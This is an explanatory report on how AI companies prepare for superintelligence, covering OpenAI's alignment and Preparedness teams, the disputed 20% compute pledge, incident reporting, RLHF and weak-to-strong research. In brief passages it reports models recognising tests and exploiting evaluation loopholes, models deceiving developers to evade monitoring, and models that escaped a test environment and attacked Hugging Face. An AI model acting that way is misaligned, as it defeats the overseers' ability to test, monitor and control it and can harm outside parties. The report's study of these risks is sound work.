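# How AI developers prepare for superintelligence: alignment teams, interpretability, publication rules and retraining

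## What the measures are and how to judge them

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, but several companies expect to build one and have proposed or adopted organisational measures to prepare for it. Some are technical, such as research into how a model works inside. Others govern the company's own conduct, including rules that can halt a training run, policies on what to publish, and access for outside evaluators. Another measure is retraining for workers whose jobs AI may change.

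Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard than superintelligence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition and still perform worse than the best human specialists in many fields.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of the difficulty lies in ensuring this when the system is unobserved, since a model that behaves well only when observed would pass most tests.

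A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses computing power as a measurable stand-in for capability. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later modifications. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law instructs a state agency to review the definitions every year.

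### How a model comes into being, and where a company can step in

A large model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network processes examples, and whenever it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The result is a vast set of numbers whose joint effect nobody designed, which is why developers can build a model and still understand its inner workings poorly.

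Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into a useful assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company spends much of that money before it knows what the finished model can do, so stopping late in development is expensive.

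The company then tests the model, and often has its own staff use it for a period before release. Under California's law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, but large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using a model internally. The company can then release the model in two broad ways. It can keep the weights and sell access, which lets it monitor use, restrict it or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can run and modify the model and nobody can recall it.

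A company can intervene at many points. It can decline to start a training run, filter the training data, change what post-training rewards, test the finished model for dangerous abilities, limit internal use, choose who gets access, and watch for harm afterwards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. This works best when the safeguards fail independently, which they may not if, for example, they all rely on a person reading the model's answers.

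### Why companies prepare before the technology exists

Post-training depends on a person or an automated system judging the model's work. The reward tracks quality as long as the rater can check the answer. When the answer is a very long program or a proof beyond the rater's ability, training rewards whatever looks right, and may then produce convincing errors or concealment. Methods that align today's models may therefore fail on systems whose work people cannot check. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work on this problem. In a milder version of it that has already appeared, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

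AI systems may also begin to speed up AI research, which Bengio and colleagues give as one way progress could accelerate dramatically. Developers could then have less time to invent a safeguard between a first warning sign and a much more capable system.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. After a "crossover point", the system itself supplies most of the effort. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next, so growth accelerates unless the difficulty rises as fast.

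*Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review of the book, mentions several early critics of the argument. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is a collection of many skills with no single place to improve them all, so one project could hardly outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds its progress, which weakens the assumption that more effort produces faster growth. Yoshua Bengio suspected that rising complexity might stall research. He now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition describes a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. The case for preparing early holds even without a dramatic acceleration, provided there is a real chance that safety research will take longer than the time available.

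Bostrom made that point about timing in his last chapter, which is summarised in *Superintelligence 29*, the notes of an online reading group. A discovery gives us an answer sooner than we would otherwise have had it. That matters little for many questions in mathematics, but an answer about AI safety loses most of its value if it arrives after the system does. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, disagreed. He compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars, because the trouble might be hundreds of years away and he did not know how to work on it productively. His claim about the timescale is weaker now that, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems write working software and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as experts do. His doubt about productive work holds up better, because methods that researchers develop on current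 models may not carry over to very different ones.

Policymakers who act early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and companies face much the same choice.

### The measures and the failures they target

The table sets each measure beside the point where it acts and the failure it targets.

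| Measure | Where it acts | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment teams: standing groups for alignment research or the assessment of long-term risk | Training and testing | Product deadlines crowd out work on long-term risk |
| Interpretability: research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations | Mainly testing | A model looks safe from outside while it pursues an unwanted goal |
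| Safety frameworks: written policies linking dangerous capability levels to required safeguards | Training, internal use, release | A company discovers a danger and proceeds anyway |
| Policies on publishing research and model weights | Release | A harmful method or model spreads beyond recall |
| Risk reports, outside evaluators and protection for staff who speak up | Testing, release and afterwards | A company misjudges or hides its own risks |
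| Worker retraining | The wider economy | People lose work faster than they can move to new jobs |

The most widely adopted measures are documents, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The measures also depend on one another. A framework can stop a release only if tests find the danger, and Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in use. Retraining differs somewhat from the other measures because it addresses a harm that even a perfectly aligned model could cause.

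### Where the proposals came from

Most of these ideas predate the models they now govern. Bostrom's book argued that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence, much as the fate of gorillas depends on people, but that people "get to make the first move". Its closing chapter recommended technical safety research, better practices among AI researchers, and a base of capable supporters and informed donors who could respond as new facts came in. The book also proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage admired the book but found few concrete proposals in it, and little guidance on which technologies to slow or how to get competing companies to invest in one another.

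The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers and others at Asilomar, California, in early January 2017. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre, described the conference as the sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The 23 principles include funding for safety research, cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners, and strict controls on systems that improve themselves. Another is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, which is close to the purpose of interpretability. The last principle, that superintelligence should serve widely shared ideals and all of humanity, nearly repeats a sentence of Bostrom's. The principles state aims but don't specify who should do what, or by when.

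In its Charter, OpenAI turned some of these aims into company commitments. Clark (2018) attached the recently published Charter to testimony given to the US Congress for OpenAI that April. OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research over time for safety and security reasons, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. This combination closely resembles differential technological development.

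OpenAI's promise to stop competing leaves the company to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to building AGI. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, with over 106,000 signatories, goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

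### Four links from effort to effect

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company wrote that safety progress should grow relative to capability progress. That ratio would make a natural yardstick, but the field has no agreed unit for either quantity. A more practical test follows each measure along a chain of four links:

- Inputs are the resources a company commits, such as staff and computing power.
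- Outputs are what those resources produce, such as findings and tools.
- Decisions are choices that come out differently as a result: the company changes a model, delays it or withholds it.
- Outcomes are fewer or smaller harms.

A safety measure can fail at any stage, from funding to final effect. A company may announce resources and never deliver them. A team may publish findings that no product group applies, or find a danger that executives decide to accept. Even withholding a model may achieve little if a competitor releases an equally capable one a month later.

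Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Here an output, the test result, led to a decision. Whether the safeguards prevented an attack is unknown, so the evidence ends at the third link, as it usually does. It is still better evidence than a budget or a list of papers. Much of the public information about the earlier links comes from the developers themselves, and the same report notes that they have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

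It is hard to show how a measure affects outcomes, and better record-keeping would only partly fix this. There are few frontier developers, and researchers cannot randomly assign safety frameworks to half of them. Developers that adopt a measure also differ from those that do not. They may have more money, more cautious leaders or more public scrutiny, any of which could reduce harm without the measure. Comparisons can also make a measure look less effective than it is, because a company with the most capable models has both more reason to adopt safeguards and more ways to cause an accident. When a company introduces several safeguards at once, it is also hard to tell which of them worked.

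The rarity of grave accidents makes the measures even harder to judge. Suppose each of 12 companies has a 1% chance of a grave accident each year, and a measure halves that chance. Over five years, the chance of no accident at any of them is about 55% without the measure and 74% with it. Five years without an accident is the more likely result either way, so it is weak evidence that the measure worked.

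### Why incident counts can mislead

Counting smaller incidents, which happen more often, does not fully solve the problem, because the number of reports depends on both how many incidents occurred and what share of them somebody noticed.

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year, detects 10% of them, and reports those 10. The next year it improves its models and its monitoring. Incidents fall to 50, and the company detects 60% of them and reports 30. Reports have tripled, although the harm has halved if the incidents are equally serious. A reader who sees only the reports would conclude that safety had worsened. Conversely, a company that cuts its monitoring can report fewer incidents while its models do more harm.

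To find the true number of incidents, an observer has to divide the number reported by the detection rate, which companies rarely know. They can estimate it by planting known incidents and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 30 out of 50, the rate is roughly 60%. This estimate is reliable only if planted incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, which is doubtful when a model can recognise a test.

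California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and from January 2027 a state office will publish anonymised totals each year. Reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the kind of incident that a company with weak monitoring is least likely to discover. Because the deadline runs from discovery, such a company may have nothing to report. Because the totals are anonymised, outsiders will not be able to use them to compare how vigilant developers are.

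## Dedicated alignment teams: mandate, resources and survival

A separate alignment team is meant to keep product deadlines from crowding out work on long-term risk. It gives that work a manager, a budget and people whose careers depend on it, but the company may still ignore everything they find.

A company that sets up a dedicated alignment team has to decide what the team is for. The team can research future systems, test current models for dangerous abilities, or advise management on whether the company is ready for what it is building. These jobs need different people and produce different things, but companies tend to give the teams similar names.

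An alignment team's reporting line determines who hears its bad news first. If the team's head reports to the chief executive or the board, a disagreement with the people building the next model reaches someone who can settle it. A head who reports to the research director works closer to the models, but the research director also wants the next model finished.

Alignment research needs computing power because many of its experiments involve training and testing models. Without a guaranteed share, an alignment team competes for chips against projects that bring in revenue. The team's power over releases can range from advice to a veto. A veto lets the team stop a release based on its findings, but it may make colleagues slower to tell the team about problems. Freedom to publish lets outsiders check and reuse the team's work, though it could expose trade secrets or harm the company's reputation.

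An alignment team needs both compute and authority over releases. If it can veto a release, it still needs compute to run the tests that would justify doing so. If it has plenty of compute but no say over releases, it may produce papers that no product group reads.

A company can also place its alignment researchers in the groups that train and ship models instead of in a separate team. OpenAI has tried both arrangements, and former staff and reporters have documented the results.

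| OpenAI team | Period | Main task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Technical research on aligning superintelligence | OpenAI moved its staff into the wider research division |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI moved its staff to other teams when its senior adviser resigned |
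| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
| Preparedness | From late 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks from frontier models | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said most of the earlier alignment team had joined.

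OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. People would first have to align that system. OpenAI proposed to use other AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. The plan depended on compute at least as much as on staff, so OpenAI's promise of compute was central to it.

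The company also defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. It did not say who would judge this, but the test was more definite than those for most corporate safety goals. The mandate was narrow. OpenAI left misuse, bias and the safety of current products to other staff, and the announcement gave the new team no role in release decisions.

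The team lasted ten months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that Sutskever never came back to work, and that the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. OpenAI announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

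Leike's explanation is that the company's priorities had changed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him publicly and agreed that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes their approach as more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. On either account, the team was structurally weak because its claim on resources depended on one senior person, who lost his influence in a dispute over the company's leadership.

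### What the 20% pledge promised

OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways in the same announcement. It first said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later added "over the next four years" and said the purpose was to solve superintelligence alignment.

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a share of the chips OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including some it had ordered, and exclude everything it bought later. Many people thought the promise was larger. The South China Morning Post reported that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. A year later, five US senators asked, in a letter that the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024) published, whether the company would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of "its computing resources" on safety research.

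The gap between the two readings grows quickly. If we count OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 as 100 units, the pledge sets aside 20. If total capacity then triples every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the fixed 20 units make up 20% ÷ 3^*t* of the total after *t* years.

The pledge is also unclear about how fast OpenAI would use the 20 units. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The table shows the calculations for the first two possibilities.

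| Years after the pledge | Total capacity | Share if 20 units run every year | Share if 5 units run every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI would have to set aside 540 units, or 27 times the fixed amount, to keep a fifth of its capacity for alignment after three years. The yearly tripling is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, an industry dataset, shows OpenAI's spending on compute growing at that rate. Capacity may grow faster than spending because each chip generation tends to do more work per dollar.

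A small share of a developer's compute can still be a large amount. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. One percent of the later figure is almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. But the models that alignment researchers need to study have also grown, so the same experiment on a leading model now costs more.

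Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

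The sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. But Leike said under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their main claim.

Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Whether that breaks the pledge depends on how the pledge and the reported share are interpreted. At the illustrative growth rate, total capacity after ten months would be about 250 units, so the full 20 units of the generous reading would be 8% of it, and the 5 units of the weaker reading would be 2%. If the reported share refers to total capacity at the time, it falls far short of the generous reading and roughly meets the weaker one at its upper end.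 If it refers to capacity in July 2023, it falls short of both. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nothing in the first year could have broken the pledge.

OpenAI replied to the senators on 31 July 2024. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, assured them that the company would keep its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added in the letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The next day Altman posted a similar statement about giving at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

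The 2023 text supports Kwon on one point, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described its work on misuse and on current models like ChatGPT as additional. Kwon and Altman widened the purpose to safety in general. Much safety work is hard to separate from making a usable product. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is part of preparing it for sale, and a company could count that compute towards the 20%.

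There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not receive a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, and OpenAI's reply does not contradict it. It is unknown whether the company as a whole met its commitment, since neither Kwon nor Altman gave a figure for the compute used. A pledge that outsiders could check would state the amount in chip-hours or as a share of current capacity, name the recipient, list the work that counts, and let an outsider see the accounts.

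### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had an advisory role. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, was the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness until he resigned in October 2024. He wrote on leaving that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and assigned the other members to existing teams.

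Brundage said that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and that the company had offered to support his independent work. He did not present his departure as a protest, though he also gave limits on publishing as a reason for it. He had helped write the company's publication policies and thought some limits were reasonable, but they had become too tight for him. His case illustrates a difficulty with purely advisory teams. Nobody inside the company is obliged to answer their advice, and outsiders who have never seen the advice cannot judge whether management acted on it.

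Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team under Joshua Achiam that Altman had announced on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company disbanded this team too and made Achiam "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) repeated this report in February 2026. Achiam had left the company by August.

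The team communicated OpenAI's mission to the public and to the company's own employees, according to a TechCrunch description quoted by Ftrain, although its name suggests alignment research. Closing it probably ended little or no technical work. Critics often list it with Superalignment as a safety team that OpenAI has dissolved, as the Italian news agency Adnkronos does in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Such lists are accurate about the number of teams but overstate the loss of research capacity.

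### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had the most immediate task of the four. OpenAI had set it up by December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to find ways of reducing them.

The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team changed often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and joined a healthcare team, describing himself as an intern. OpenAI announced neither change at the time, according to Obsolete. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work and that a committee of staff called the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. In February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

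A wider reorganisation followed in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that OpenAI merged the management of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment and a vice president of research, took charge of both, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

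In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's subjects, such as biology and cyber, to senior staff in existing teams. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that the company connected the change to its preparations to go public. Engadget refers to staff cuts, but *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

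OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and gave the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

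The Financial Times and OpenAI largely agree that separate leaders handle separate kinds of risk, but they differ on whether those leaders still form a team. Adnkronos reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves, which suggests that he no longer oversees the other risks. OpenAI's statement mentions no head of Preparedness below Jain. These details make the Financial Times's description of the structure more convincing, though "disbanded" is a strong word for a change in which the same kinds of work continue under one executive.

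In April 2025, OpenAI had already described the work as spread over several teams, so the change was also less abrupt than the headlines suggested. Neither side has said publicly whether anyone still works full-time on comparing the risks and judging the model as a whole.

### One team or many

Companies have a serious argument for spreading alignment staff across other teams. A separate team may study models that are a generation behind, or learn about a design decision after colleagues have made it. Researchers who sit with the people training the next model can change its training data or rewards while that is still easy. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it said it was moving the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes took the idea seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt.

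Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar case for the July 2026 merger. He told staff that the company was training models much faster and releasing them on shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, he said integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

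Constantin summarized the objection in her account of the Preparedness changes, writing that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Some dangers span several subjects. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company poses a cyber risk, and it also raises the question of whether its developer can control it. Separate specialists might each find their own part acceptable. The agreed facts leave two bodies that could combine their assessments, Jain's office and the Safety Advisory Group. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the group's chair decided which safeguards were necessary. Either body could work, but both depend on specialists passing up the right information, and the specialists' line managers may be under pressure to release products.

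Another objection to having one executive run both research and safety is that it may make safety staff less independent. The executive can settle disagreements quickly, and safety staff may gain a more powerful advocate, but those disagreements may never reach the chief executive or the board. Relations between managers and safety staff also affect independence. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had breached its trust, while the researchers linked their dismissal to their safety work (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

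Constantin also stresses that the reported break-up came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-up therefore cannot have caused the attack, and having a Preparedness team did not prevent it.

The two models can be combined. A company could place most researchers with the people who train models and keep a small central group that has its own compute, sees every result and reports outside the research division. That would address the complaint about isolation while keeping an independent view. But it costs more, and the central group would still depend on an influential supporter staying in their job.

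### Other developers

Google DeepMind has kept more of its safety research together. In February 2024 it brought existing teams and new staff into an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. This makes the work visible inside a very large company, but it does not guarantee the teams compute or influence on products.

Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, and the company presents safety as its purpose. Within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to lead a team working on much the same problems. John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI after Leike, joined Anthropic in August 2024 but left within months. Scandinaro moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI. When a company dissolves an alignment team, the researchers may stay in the field, but the company loses them and they lose access to its unreleased models.

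Microsoft and Meta have both closed teams with broader mandates. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most members to generative AI products. These teams dealt mainly with harms from current systems, so their closure is weak evidence about preparation for superintelligence. Both companies have since formed groups with "superintelligence" in their names, but these names, like Mission Alignment's, are a poor guide to the groups' work, which is mainly to build more capable models.

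Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024, does away with the division. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, quotes its aim of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and reports total funding of $8 billion. The company also says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead.

The company has no chatbot to ship every few months, so its researchers do not lose chips to a product group. They still have to divide compute between making a system more capable and making it safe, and the company is so private that it can make that choice without any outsider knowing. Investors who have put in billions may also want a product sooner than the founders do. Working without a product removes one source of conflict that hurt Superalignment, but there is little public evidence yet of what the company has produced.

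### Measuring investment from outside

Developers do not publish comparable accounts of what they spend on alignment, so outsiders have tried to estimate it, most simply by counting staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at leading AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

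Counts like this depend heavily on who qualifies. If a hypothetical company has 5,000 employees and 100 of them do alignment research, the share is 2%. Including another 250 people who work on security, content moderation and safety policy raises it to 7%. A count based on job titles will also miss an alignment researcher whose title is "research engineer", and this mistake becomes more likely when a company disperses its team. The percentage can fall without any cut to alignment staff, for instance when a company hires a thousand salespeople. Even so, a count of a few hundred people would have to be very wrong for alignment researchers to be a substantial part of the industry, so the column's broad conclusion is more reliable than any exact percentage.

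Fortune reported in August 2024 that over half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left within a few months. A drop like that inside one company can be more informative than a single headcount because it depends less on who counts as safety staff, provided that the person counting uses the same definition before and after. The departures may still include people whom OpenAI later replaced.

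Another measure is the share of a company's publications that are about safety. One independent analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model estimate from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then sorted the titles into safety and non-safety and fitted a trend for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Even with fairly lenient 90% confidence intervals, the companies' ranges overlapped or nearly did.

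The result for Anthropic is at odds with the company's reputation, probably partly because the analyst had not collected posts from a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Google DeepMind's share is hard to interpret because the company also publishes a lot of work in biology and other sciences that has little to do with its frontier models. Companies also keep most research on making models more capable private, so the total needed to calculate safety's share is largely missing. And the method gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a large team a year. The results reflect what companies choose to publish and are weak evidence of how they divide their effort.

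Job advertisements show what a company intends to do before it has published anything. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would let researchers track the share of safety jobs over time. That share would be an imperfect measure of whether safety teams are growing, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, and a company that has just lost half its safety staff may advertise more safety jobs than one that has kept its staff.

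Companies also reassign existing employees. In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company that does this gives up the product work those engineers would have done. But security work protects a model from theft and privacy work protects its users, and neither does much to make the model pursue the right goals. Such a move could therefore add up to 150 people to a broad count of safety staff without adding any alignment researchers.

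## What alignment research has changed in the models

The clearest case of alignment research changing a product is the training method behind ChatGPT, which is older than the Superalignment team. The method made models easier to sell as well as better behaved.

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of post-training that turns people's preferences between answers into a reward for the model. OpenAI's alignment team, co-led by Jan Leike, applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT.

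*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, policy training, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

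The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so they rank the answers but don't measure whether either is good.

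The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Its scores fell on some standard language tests, a drop that researchers call an "alignment tax". The team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training back in.

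A model that follows instructions and makes things up less often is both safer and a better product. Most of the training prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, and nearly half of those in the comparison data asked the model to generate text. The training therefore improved the model at what customers were already trying to do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a critical view of this, that "alignment" has come to mean "business alignment", or fitting a model to preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code. RLHF changed the models, and by making them useful it also gave companies more reason to build bigger ones.

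Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general. The method also depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Superalignment team set out to study what happens when raters can't.

### Weak teachers and strong students

No superhuman model exists to experiment on, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on the Superalignment team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave an upper limit for its performance.

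Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 90% after training on correct labels. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct labels. The measure is unstable when the two models' scores are close. If the gap is only two points, one point of noise can change the PGR by 0.5.

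Burns and colleagues hoped that the student would outperform its teacher rather than copy its errors, because pre-training had already taught it most of what it needed and the labels only had to show it which task to do. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, typically recovered about half the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, though passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped.

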